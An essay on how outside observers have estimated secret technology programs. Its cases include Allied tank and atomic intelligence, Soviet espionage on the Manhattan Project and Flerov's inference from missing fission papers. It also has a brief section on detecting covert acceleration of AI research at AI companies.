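# Inferring Secret Technology Programs from Outside: The Historical Record and Its Use for Hidden AI Research

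## What an outside estimate of a secret program has to answer

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to assess technical programs that other governments were hiding from them, including programs to build atomic bombs, long-range missiles, a Moon rocket and nerve gas. A secret program is an organised technical effort whose owners hide its existence, scale, progress or purpose. An outside estimate is a judgement about such a program by people without authorised access to it. Many of these estimates stayed classified for decades, but enough are now public, along with records of the programs themselves, for historians to compare the estimates with what the programs were actually doing.

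In August 1942, American and British intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Germany was producing about 1,550 tanks a month. Analysts at the American embassy in London, who began studying the serial numbers on captured equipment in 1943, estimated 327 for the same month. German ministry records, which the Allies obtained after the war, gave 342. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) reports these figures. The agencies knew that Germany was building tanks, and why, but they overestimated the number by a factor of four and a half.

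### Four questions

An estimator has to determine whether a secret program exists, what it is for, how large it is, and when it will reach its goal. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another.

American analysts knew by 1946 that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but they misjudged when it would be ready. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. The Soviets tested it on 29 August 1949.

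British intelligence misjudged India's intentions. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's combined assessments, conceded that India could explode a nuclear device at short notice and hide the preparations, but thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons program within five years. India exploded its first device in May 1974. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German nuclear assessments, treats the committee's reassurance as unfounded.

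An outside estimate can be wrong about whether a program exists, as in Iraq. The country had run a nuclear weapons program before 1991, and in October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that it was rebuilding one. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had not tried to.

Information about a program's purpose is harder to collect than information about the other three. India and Argentina looked alike because both were interested in "peaceful" nuclear explosions, disliked the international non-proliferation rules, and had a regional rival. India eventually built an arsenal, while Argentina never did and probably never meant to. The same comparison of three countries' assessments found that more information about intentions did not by itself make the assessments more accurate.

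The answers to these questions also depend on one another. Analysts had no direct evidence of when the Soviet bomb would be ready, so they estimated the date from the size of the program, and the size from the uranium ore they thought the Soviets had. Their mistake about the ore therefore led to a mistake about the date.

### Kinds of evidence

Estimators work from signatures, the observable traces a program leaves, such as a building, a power line, a gas in the air or a gap in journal publications. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sorts American collection into six disciplines: signals, imagery, measurement and signature, human-source, open-source and geospatial intelligence. For the historical cases, sorting by the kind of evidence the analyst had is more convenient. The early watch on the Soviet bomb, which Steury (2005) describes in *How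 the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, included nearly every kind.

The CIA's analysts of Soviet atomic research were physicists and engineers, many of them from the American wartime bomb project, and they hoped at first to follow Soviet progress in published papers. Readers can learn from such papers what a country's scientists know and who works on what, as long as the authorities let them publish. But open Soviet discussion of atomic research had already ended with the outbreak of the war, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country.

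Intercepted communications were more useful for locating people than for learning how their research was going. The Soviets had recruited German scientists after the war, and Western intelligence read the letters they sent to their families in East Germany. In 1946 the members of Nikolaus Riehl's team, who came from a German maker of uranium metal, all wrote home from the same Moscow post office box. That October, a letter from Riehl was postmarked Elektrostal, a new complex 40 miles east of Moscow, which showed where the team was. Soviet censors had gone through the letters, and nothing in them revealed the team's progress.

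Human sources can report what happens inside a building. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist just back from a job interview with Riehl, crossed into West Berlin in 1946 and reported that Riehl's team was making uranium at Elektrostal on a production scale. A source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of distilled calcium bound for Elektrostal. Calcium that pure is used to separate uranium metal from its ore. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified records, has posted the account of a man who watched a nuclear explosion near Semipalatinsk in late 1955. Analysts later concluded that he had seen the first Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

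It is hard to tell a good source from a bad one. Ruggles and Brodie recalled that wartime agents and prisoners contradicted each other so thoroughly that an analyst could find a report to support any output figure for any German plant. Analysts fell back on what seemed reasonable to them, which meant what they already believed.

Photographs from aircraft, and later from satellites, offer a check on such reports. Interpreters who re-examined wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld could identify the calcium building and confirm the inside source's production figures. Overhead imagery is good for determining location, dimensions and the pace of construction, but it reveals little about what happens indoors or what the owners want the product for. Analysts also need to know where to look.

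Physical samples are harder to dispute. In 1947 the CIA tested calcium from Bitterfeld and confirmed that it was suitable for making uranium. A sample links a material to a process, but it gives little indication of scale, and it comes after the event. The radioactive debris that American aircraft collected in September 1949 proved that the Soviets had a bomb only after they had exploded it.

Captured equipment, the source of the good tank figure, is usually available only in wartime. Analysts learn from it what factories had made up to the date of capture, and only for the items that soldiers recorded. Ruggles and Brodie reported two failures. Field teams neglected assault guns, so estimates of assault gun production were far too low. Analysts also used parts of the V-1 flying bomb to estimate that 18,000 bombs were made in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably held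 the number of finished bombs to 6,000 or fewer.

The evidence on the Soviet program was rather good by 1947. Letters, a returning physicist, an agent, photographs and a laboratory test all pointed to large-scale uranium production. Steury shows that analysts noticed this implied two plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had too little ore to feed them. In fact, Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals. More collection at Bitterfeld would not have corrected the error, because the analysts already had the right facts and gave them too little weight.

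### National Intelligence Estimates

Since 1950, American intelligence agencies have given their joint judgement on large questions in National Intelligence Estimates, or NIEs. *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a directive that describes NIEs as the "authoritative written judgments" of the intelligence community. A Special NIE, or SNIE, is one that the agencies write at short notice.

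*Intelligence Estimates*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes how a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the intelligence agencies then review it together, sometimes at great length, before the agency heads consider it. The readers are the President, the National Security Council, department heads, senior commanders and Congress. An NIE covers only foreign developments and does not compare American forces with foreign ones.

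A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a negotiated document, and its readers may want a single number or date when its writers would rather give several. The 1948 memorandum on the Soviet bomb predates the first NIEs by two years but was similar. The CIA wrote it, and the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence branches of the State, Army and Air Force departments concurred. All five agreed on a date four years too late, which shows that agreement is no safeguard when everyone reasons from the same assumption.

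In 2004, the Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the major key judgements in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*.

### How to score an estimate

The simplest score is the error factor, the estimate divided by the true value, so a perfect estimate scores 1. The agencies' tank figure has an error factor of 1,550 ÷ 342, or about 4.5, and the serial-number figure has one of 327 ÷ 342, or 0.96. An ordinary average of error factors can mislead. An estimate four times too high (4) and one four times too low (0.25) are equally bad, but their ordinary average is 2.1, which wrongly suggests a tendency to overestimate. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.

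Dates have no natural zero, so the fair comparison is between the predicted wait and the actual one. In late July 1948, the CIA's most probable date for the Soviet bomb was about 59 months away. The bomb came after 13 months, so the predicted wait was about 4.5 times as long as the actual one. This error was as large as the one about tanks but in the opposite direction, since the agencies overrated German industry and underrated Soviet physics.

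The direction of an error is worth recording separately, because errors on both sides of the truth suggest poor information, while errors that keep falling on one side more likely come from a habit or an incentive. One contributor to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of the agency's Soviet analysis, describes such a habit among analysts of Soviet forces, who leaned toward the most plausible worst case because an underestimate might bring defeat while an overestimate would only waste money. The 1948 memorandum erred the other way, so this habit was evidently not universal.

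Many estimators give a range, which can later be checked against what happened. In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, about four months before that range began. The 1948 memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible", ten months after the actual test. Steury concludes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate" with further analysis. His last example is a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The National Security Archive has found a later report, in which CIA analysts repeated the estimate of mid-1953 three days before Truman told the public that the Soviets already had the bomb.

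The width of a range matters too, because a wide enough range will contain the truth whatever it turns out to be. An estimate can also be correct only because of how it was worded. Earlier in 1969 the British committee had predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but anyone who had relied on it would have felt misled.

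A single outcome can't show whether a probability was well judged. If a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. The solution, Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is to check many such judgements together. Generals should win about seven in ten of the battles they rate at 70%. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scored assessments in bulk and found that close to 80% of the testable American ones from 1957 to 1966 were correct. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) lists two tests that agencies apply besides accuracy, which are whether the analysts followed sound method and whether the product made a difference to a decision. Only the accuracy test requires somebody to learn the truth, and Riehle considers none of the three perfect.

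We know the truth only about programs that came to light. A program that was never discovered is a miss that nobody can count, so the measured detection rate probably overstates how well intelligence agencies do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives two reasons to worry less about this for nuclear weapons. A state that wants to deter others has reason to tell them about its weapons, and new leaders may reveal an old program. Even so, Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, and the evidence on whether some state secretly tested one in 1979 remains mixed. There is even less reassurance for programs whose owners gain nothing by announcing them.

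### Why the record matters for AI

AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI systems speed up a developer's own AI research, compared with the same staff and computers without them. A factor of 2 would mean a year's progress in six months. A company could raise that factor considerably before outsiders knew, because it uses its newest systems internally first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility". The existence and purpose of these programs are hardly in dispute, since the companies advertise both. The open questions are size and timing, and most of the evidence on them comes from the companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported for themselves, but cautions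 that it is likely overstated. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not establish how much research had sped up, because more automation may be needed just to keep up the present pace, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) would not ordinarily help either, because it is restricted to foreign developments. The methods outsiders used to study earlier secret programs are therefore of interest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that methods once used to find covert weapons programs, including informants and intercepted signals, might also find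 covert AI projects. But it rates AI research as the harder target, because chips and data centers are the only input with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips.

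## Learning that a program exists: Soviet intelligence and the Manhattan Project

Between 1942 and 1945 the United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret program called the Manhattan Project. Its security officers kept it secret from Germany and Japan but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union, an ally at the time. Soviet leaders had evidence of the program from stolen British and American information and from a letter by a young physicist, who had noticed that Western journals no longer published papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium.

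### How the news reached Moscow

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium rather than the tons others had imagined. The British government asked six physicists, known as the MAUD committee, to check the claim. They reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb was possible within two to three years.

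The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates Moscow's first report of Western talk of an atomic bomb to September 1941. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian and the author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, says the report arrived in October. Either date is most of a year before the US Army set up its bomb organisation. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who knew of the MAUD discussions. Cairncross was one of the Cambridge Five, a group of Britons who spied for the Soviets, but in 1993 he denied passing on this information. Donald Maclean, another of the five, sent word of a possible bomb at around the same time. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, on an independent researcher's website, says Moscow had sent out a questionnaire on the subject that summer,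 which would mean it was already looking for such information.

Other early reports were much worse. *Yellow Notebook #1* (Vassiliev, 2008) contains a copy of a cable of 24 November 1941 from the Soviet intelligence file on the bomb. According to the cable, the American chemist Harold Urey and two colleagues were in London with a hugely powerful explosive they had already invented, and were trying to regulate its force so that the aircraft dropping it could get more than 200 miles away. The story had come from Urey's assistant through a doctor. Moscow did nothing with any of these reports for almost a year.

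In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, wrote to Stalin. He had looked through recent foreign journals and found no articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and had made their research secret, and he urged Stalin to resume Soviet research and build a bomb.

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order of the State Defense Committee, the small body that ran the Soviet war effort. The order, as quoted in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), required the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Work began slowly. *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), a progress report to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, available from the Wilson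 Center, lists a new laboratory in Kazan under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. But the equipment for separating uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, existed only as a draft, though it had been due by 1 January.

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence that autumn and sent Molotov an analysis of it on 27 November. In February 1943 the leadership made him scientific head of the uranium work. In March he wrote two reviews by hand, of 14 and 8 pages, for the deputy premier, Mikhail Pervukhin. Yuli Khariton, who later led the design of the Soviet bomb, describes the reviews in an article with Yuri Smirnov, reposted by Libmonster. Kurchatov compared the results of Soviet physicists with the stolen data to decide which lines of research should come first.

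Moscow meanwhile pressed its officers in the United States to find sources inside the American project. American security officers caught several, at Berkeley in 1943 and in the project's Chicago laboratory in early 1944, but missed others. The NSA (1974) partly decrypted an August 1943 message from New York to Moscow about information on the project from a source called "Kvant".

The most valuable sources worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist, volunteered to spy for the Soviets in late 1941 and reached Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists. Theodore Hall, another physicist, volunteered in November 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass and Hall both knew something about implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium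 bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. None of the three knew that the other two were spying.

### What the empty journals could show

Flerov's conclusion was correct, but the American silence had begun for a different reason. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the history of that silence from physicists' letters and interviews. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their fission results. The plan failed that April when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris decided to publish. After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld papers on fission and any other subject of possible military interest, while Americans went on publishing.

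On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter on the production of neptunium, a step toward plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. The government took no part, and its uranium committee was close to inactive. President Roosevelt did not tell his scientists to go ahead with exploring a bomb until October 1941. Anyone who had drawn Flerov's conclusion in late 1940 would have been wrong, because the Americans censored their journals before they had much of a program to hide.

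The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the silence pointed to a bomb program. It is the probability of the silence if a program existed, divided by its probability if none did. British silence was very weak evidence. Britain was at war, and its scientists would have withheld fission papers with or without a bomb program, so the ratio was close to 1. American silence was stronger evidence because it began while the United States was neutral. Suppose, for illustration, that fission papers were certain to disappear if the Americans had a bomb program and had a 30% chance of disappearing if they did not. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. A reader who had previously thought a program as likely as not should have raised its probability to about 77%. That would have been enough to justify sending a spy, but not starting a crash program.

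Most physicists at the time would have thought even 30% was high. When Szilard first suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart considers the self-censorship a unique case. Flerov reasoned well from what an outsider could know, but he was also lucky that the Americans had a program by the time he wrote.

Soviet journals would have misled an observer who reasoned as Georgy Flerov did when he inferred an American bomb program from missing fission papers. Soviet fission research largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich left a paper on the size of a bomb unpublished, Kurchatov went to protect warships against magnetic mines, and many of his colleagues went to the front. An American who counted Soviet fission papers in early 1942 would have found the same gap and might have inferred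 a Soviet bomb program that did not exist. One way to tell a secret program from a halt in research is to check neighbouring fields. If physicists have left for the front or other war work, papers on most subjects should become scarce. If only one subject disappears while its authors remain at their universities, somebody is probably hiding it.

That comparison requires a reader who knows what the journals ought to contain. Flerov had been one of Kurchatov's graduate students. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and they repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays. He therefore knew which questions other laboratories would be trying to answer next. He also had a paper in the *Physical Review*. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, notes that the paper directly interested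 hundreds of nuclear physicists yet went practically unnoticed after publication. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular account of his life, makes the reasonable point that someone else might not have noticed the missing articles.

The censorship showed that something was going on, but it protected the details. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve in a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him not to. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors could make what we now call plutonium. Soviet physicists learned these things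 only from spies or by working them out themselves. The restrictions outlasted the war, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement in which the Army proposed to relax them.

### Whether the letter or the spies moved Stalin

Historians give different accounts of what persuaded Stalin. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, an article in an online journal of American studies, credits Flerov, saying that Stalin doubted the reports from Britain until he read about the missing papers. Holloway says in his interview that information about German work on a bomb reached Stalin separately, and that Abram Ioffe, the senior physicist who had trained many of the others, drafted the September order. Kovalchuk and colleagues emphasise a report by the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, which the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria condensed for Stalin that autumn. They conclude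 that the leaders listened to scientists because intelligence supported what the scientists said.

Some of the disagreement comes from who released which papers. The introduction to *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки* ("The Copenhagen operation of Soviet intelligence") notes that the intelligence service had declassified documents on its contribution while the physicists' and engineers' papers were still secret. Russian archives have since released much more, but the early accounts relied on the intelligence service's files. Kovalchuk and his colleagues, for their part, work at the institute that Kurchatov founded.

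The dates suggest that neither the letter nor the spies' reports were enough alone. Reports from Britain had been in Moscow for about half a year without result when Flerov wrote, and another five months passed before the order. Earlier appeals from physicists had failed. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had asked for a military nuclear program against the advice of leading Moscow scientists, and the Soviets did not start one. Unlike Maslov, Flerov could offer a sign that foreigners were already at work.

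The order only commissioned a feasibility study, and in 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory still had only about 100 people, including support staff. After a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Beria that the work abroad was on a scale never seen in the history of science and that the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". By 1945 the Soviets had some of the best intelligence that any country has had on a rival's secret program, but it took the bombing of Hiroshima to make them act on it fully. Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks later, on 20 August 1945.

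### Deciding whether the material was genuine

Beria distrusted the first reports because they were too good, and he suspected that the Cambridge Five were part of a trap. This was reasonable, since British intelligence would have gained a great deal by luring the Soviets into an expensive and useless project during a war. His suspicion also delayed the Soviets, although they had little time to spare for uranium in late 1941, with the German army approaching Moscow.

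Kurchatov, unlike Beria, could judge the contents. After reading a Russian translation of the MAUD report, he wrote that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had clearly written the report. In an unpublished 1941 paper, the Soviet theorists Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD figure of 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. The agreement is limited confirmation, because Zeldovich and Khariton had relied on an earlier paper by Peierls, whose work was also behind the MAUD report, so an error in his method could have made both figures wrong.

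Later the Soviets could compare their sources. Hall's information was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it. Neither man knew about the other, so they could not have coordinated a false story, and American counterintelligence would have had to control both to plant one. The comparison was a good test of the men's honesty but a weaker test of the physics, because both worked at Los Alamos and would have passed on any mistakes the laboratory made.

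The most reliable way to check the intelligence was to repeat the work in the Soviet Union. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where his information came from, and many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. His colleagues admired his scientific intuition, but often he had already read the American answer. Because he could not hand the results over, his physicists had to derive them or measure them again. Kovalchuk and colleagues consider the intelligence useless without such calculations, but say that it saved Soviet scientists from some mistakes and helped them choose the direction of research. The physicists could not check some of the intelligence at first. In early 1945 Fuchs reported that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission, which complicates the design of a bomb. Flerov had found the same process in uranium, but the Soviets had almost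 no plutonium to measure. A cyclotron in Kurchatov's laboratory had begun work only the previous September and could make only minute quantities.

After Fuchs passed on American ideas for the hydrogen bomb in 1948, the Soviets showed the material to Zeldovich's group but withheld it from Igor Tamm's. Andrei Sakharov, who was in Tamm's group, came up with the design that the Soviets tested first, in 1953. Intentionally or not, this gave some idea of what Soviet theorists could do without the American material.

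Soviet leaders remained wary of deception. In January 1946, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, Stalin told Kurchatov to verify espionage material personally because intelligence services regularly planted false information. Two months earlier, a Soviet physicist had asked Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had worked with the Americans, 22 questions prepared by Soviet scientists. Kurchatov found the answers valuable, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books, but the letter was written to defend the disputed memoirs of the intelligence officer in charge. Beria also distrusted his own scientists. When shown a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. A physicist told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it.

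### How much time the spies saved

The Department of Energy's history estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, drawing on Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* and a history of the KGB by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate about a year. All these figures are untestable judgements about how much longer Soviet physicists would have needed without espionage.

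The argument that espionage saved the Soviet program a lot of time is that its first bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Without it, they would have had to develop implosion themselves.

However, the stolen design saved time only if the Soviets would otherwise have had to wait for one. They also lacked uranium and plutonium. In August 1945 they did not know where their uranium would come from, and after they built a plutonium reactor, problems forced them to shut it down for a year. These delays would have given the designers more time to work out their own bomb, so they reduce the time that the stolen design saved. But spies also reported on how to produce plutonium and enrich uranium, which makes the total saving harder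 to estimate. For comparison, Khariton helped to find 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. It seems plausible that espionage saved roughly a year to a year and a half, but the "at least" in the American estimate seems too confident for the evidence.

### Rumours in Germany and Japan

Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States. The Americans caught most of its agents quickly, and none got inside the Manhattan Project. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that Britain, America or both had a bomb project, but learned nothing more. Japan, which had a modest atomic research program, also heard rumours and had no spy in the project. The Soviets had the advantage of sympathisers. Most of their atomic spies volunteered out of communist conviction. In the summer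 of 1944, a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York and left a package of secret documents on the project. Soviet officers never identified him.

The Germans were also poor judges of the rumours they heard. After the war the British held the leading German atomic scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. When Werner Heisenberg heard on the six o'clock news that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, he thought some dilettante had fooled the Americans. By nine o'clock the group accepted that the news was true, but Heisenberg was still unclear about how much uranium a bomb required. Historians dispute whether he had miscalculated, had never tried seriously, or had hidden what he knew. Whatever the reason, physicists who did not expect to build a bomb during the war had little reason to believe that someone else was about to. By one common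 account, Japanese physicists concluded that no country could build one before the war ended.

As a practical rule, an outsider can learn where to look from silence in the journals or from a rumour, but needs a human source to learn what is there. Flerov could infer that a program existed, but he could not have learned from the journals that it was making plutonium or how the bomb worked. Fuchs supplied both. The evidence did not arrive in that order, since the British report reached Moscow before Flerov wrote, but neither kind could replace the other.

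Human sources have limits too. Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July 1945 and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the yield was far larger. Holloway has seen no document showing that the Soviets knew of the plan to drop the bomb on Japan. The spies at Los Alamos could describe the weapon in detail but were not the people deciding how to use it. Stalin had set his attack on Japan for 10 August. After Hiroshima he moved it up by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could join it.

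## Testing the fear of a rival: Allied estimates of the German atomic bomb

While Soviet agents were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb program, American and British scientists were worrying about a German one. Germany's nuclear research project was small and never went much beyond reactor experiments, and from 1941 the Allies collected evidence suggesting this. The British were largely convinced by the end of 1943. The general in charge of the American program was not convinced until the spring of 1945, after his own men had searched the German laboratories.

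### Why Germany seemed to be ahead

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Within a year Germany had taken over Europe's most productive uranium mine, in Czechoslovakia, and stopped selling its ore. In 1940 the German army captured Belgium, where a mining company stored uranium ore from the Congo. It also captured the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, the only large source of heavy water. Heavy water can serve as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium.

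Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, perhaps the best theoretical physicist still in Europe. He toured American universities in the summer of 1939, turned down several jobs and went home, and his friends concluded that he meant to serve his country. In January 1940 Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist whom the Germans had forced out of his institute in Berlin, arrived in the United States. He reported that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics or isotope separation was going in and out of the institute. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) considers the fear of a German bomb reasonable given all this.

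These facts were good evidence that Germany was interested and had the means, but they showed almost nothing about its progress, so American scientists estimated that from their own program. In June 1942 the chemist Harold Urey assumed that the Germans had a one-year head start and worked as efficiently as the Americans. Since an American plant for separating isotopes would take two years, he concluded that the Germans would have one running by the summer of 1943. The same month Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943.

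Compton had no real intelligence. In one of the few reports from Europe, a German physicist's son had told a friend of Leo Szilard's that the Germans had a chain reaction running. By July Compton was writing that the reaction might have been running for two or three months and that the Germans might soon spread radioactive material over Allied cities. Some scientists sent their families out of Chicago because they expected such an attack on Christmas Day.

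In the spring of 1942, the Americans found that a bomb would need less uranium-235 than they had thought. Once they believed they could build one, they assumed the Germans could too, and so the fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of that year. This is mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks and builds as one's own side would.

### What Germany had by then

*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reconstructs the German effort from its secret reports. The army had run the project since the outbreak of war. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results during the war, and the army handed the project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, became convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile.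 He started the V-2 rocket program instead, which cost about 2 billion marks, compared with perhaps 10 million for the whole wartime nuclear project.

Laboratory work in the two countries was about level at that moment. Heisenberg's group in Leipzig built a pile of uranium and heavy water that multiplied neutrons in about May 1942, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did the same with graphite in place of heavy water a month or two later. Neither pile could sustain a chain reaction. After that the Americans pulled far ahead. Germany produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the entire war, while one American pilot reactor, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, held 100,000. On 15 December 1942, Bush told the Vice President and the Secretary of War that the Germans might be six months or a year ahead. Fermi's team had achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction earlier that month,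 which the Germans never managed to do.

Historians still disagree about whether to call the German project a bomb program. Mark Walker thinks that whether the physicists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means, and says they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues find no German work on the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the process that makes a uranium bomb work, and conclude that a bomb program never started. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, describes the early project as a bomb project, but says that by the autumn of 1941 Heisenberg no longer believed Germany could build a bomb before the war ended. They differ about intentions, but none of them claims that Germany made the large industrial effort the Allies feared.

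### Physicists who had not moved

Rudolf Peierls, whose calculation with Otto Frisch had started the British program, looked for signs of a German one in German journals and published lists of university lectures. A bomb project would have to take physicists away from their universities, but he found that most of them were still teaching their usual subjects. He concluded that some atomic research was going on, probably involving Heisenberg and a few others, but that Germany had no crash program, and he called his findings "reassuring". Georgy Flerov used the same kind of evidence to infer that a secret program did exist when he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing.

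Klaus Fuchs, who volunteered to spy for the Soviets at about that time, helped with the British search. In late 1941 he examined a German paper on the energy needed to separate isotopes and judged that it had little practical value, though he warned that it might be a "blind". In August 1942 he and Peierls surveyed about six months of German literature and found little of importance.

German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, including some by Hahn and Heisenberg. Heisenberg also published a book on cosmic rays. According to Popp and colleagues, Soviet scientists inferred from the book that Germany was not working on a bomb.

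The Americans were warier of such evidence. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, studied a newly published German paper on the half-life of uranium-238. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he cautioned that they might be feigning ignorance. That was a reasonable concern about a single paper, but it is much harder to believe that the Germans had faked hundreds of papers and the teaching schedules of whole departments, because the physicists would have had to do most of the work anyway. However, Peierls could notice only the absence of people he had heard of, and Germany might have used army engineers and young physicists who were unknown abroad.

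The British also had a source who knew the scientists personally. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist, spied for Britain while working in Germany for the scientific publisher Springer. His job brought him into contact with the scientists, and he understood their work well enough to tell a reactor experiment from a bomb, which an intelligence officer without scientific training would have struggled to do. With help from Rosbaud and other sources, the British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, which suggested that he was not running a secret weapons laboratory.

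### Heavy water

Heavy water was the most alarming sign, because it had few other uses and the Germans clearly wanted more of it. But the amounts were small. Norsk Hydro at first produced about 10 kilograms a month, and German improvements eventually raised this to 180 kilograms.

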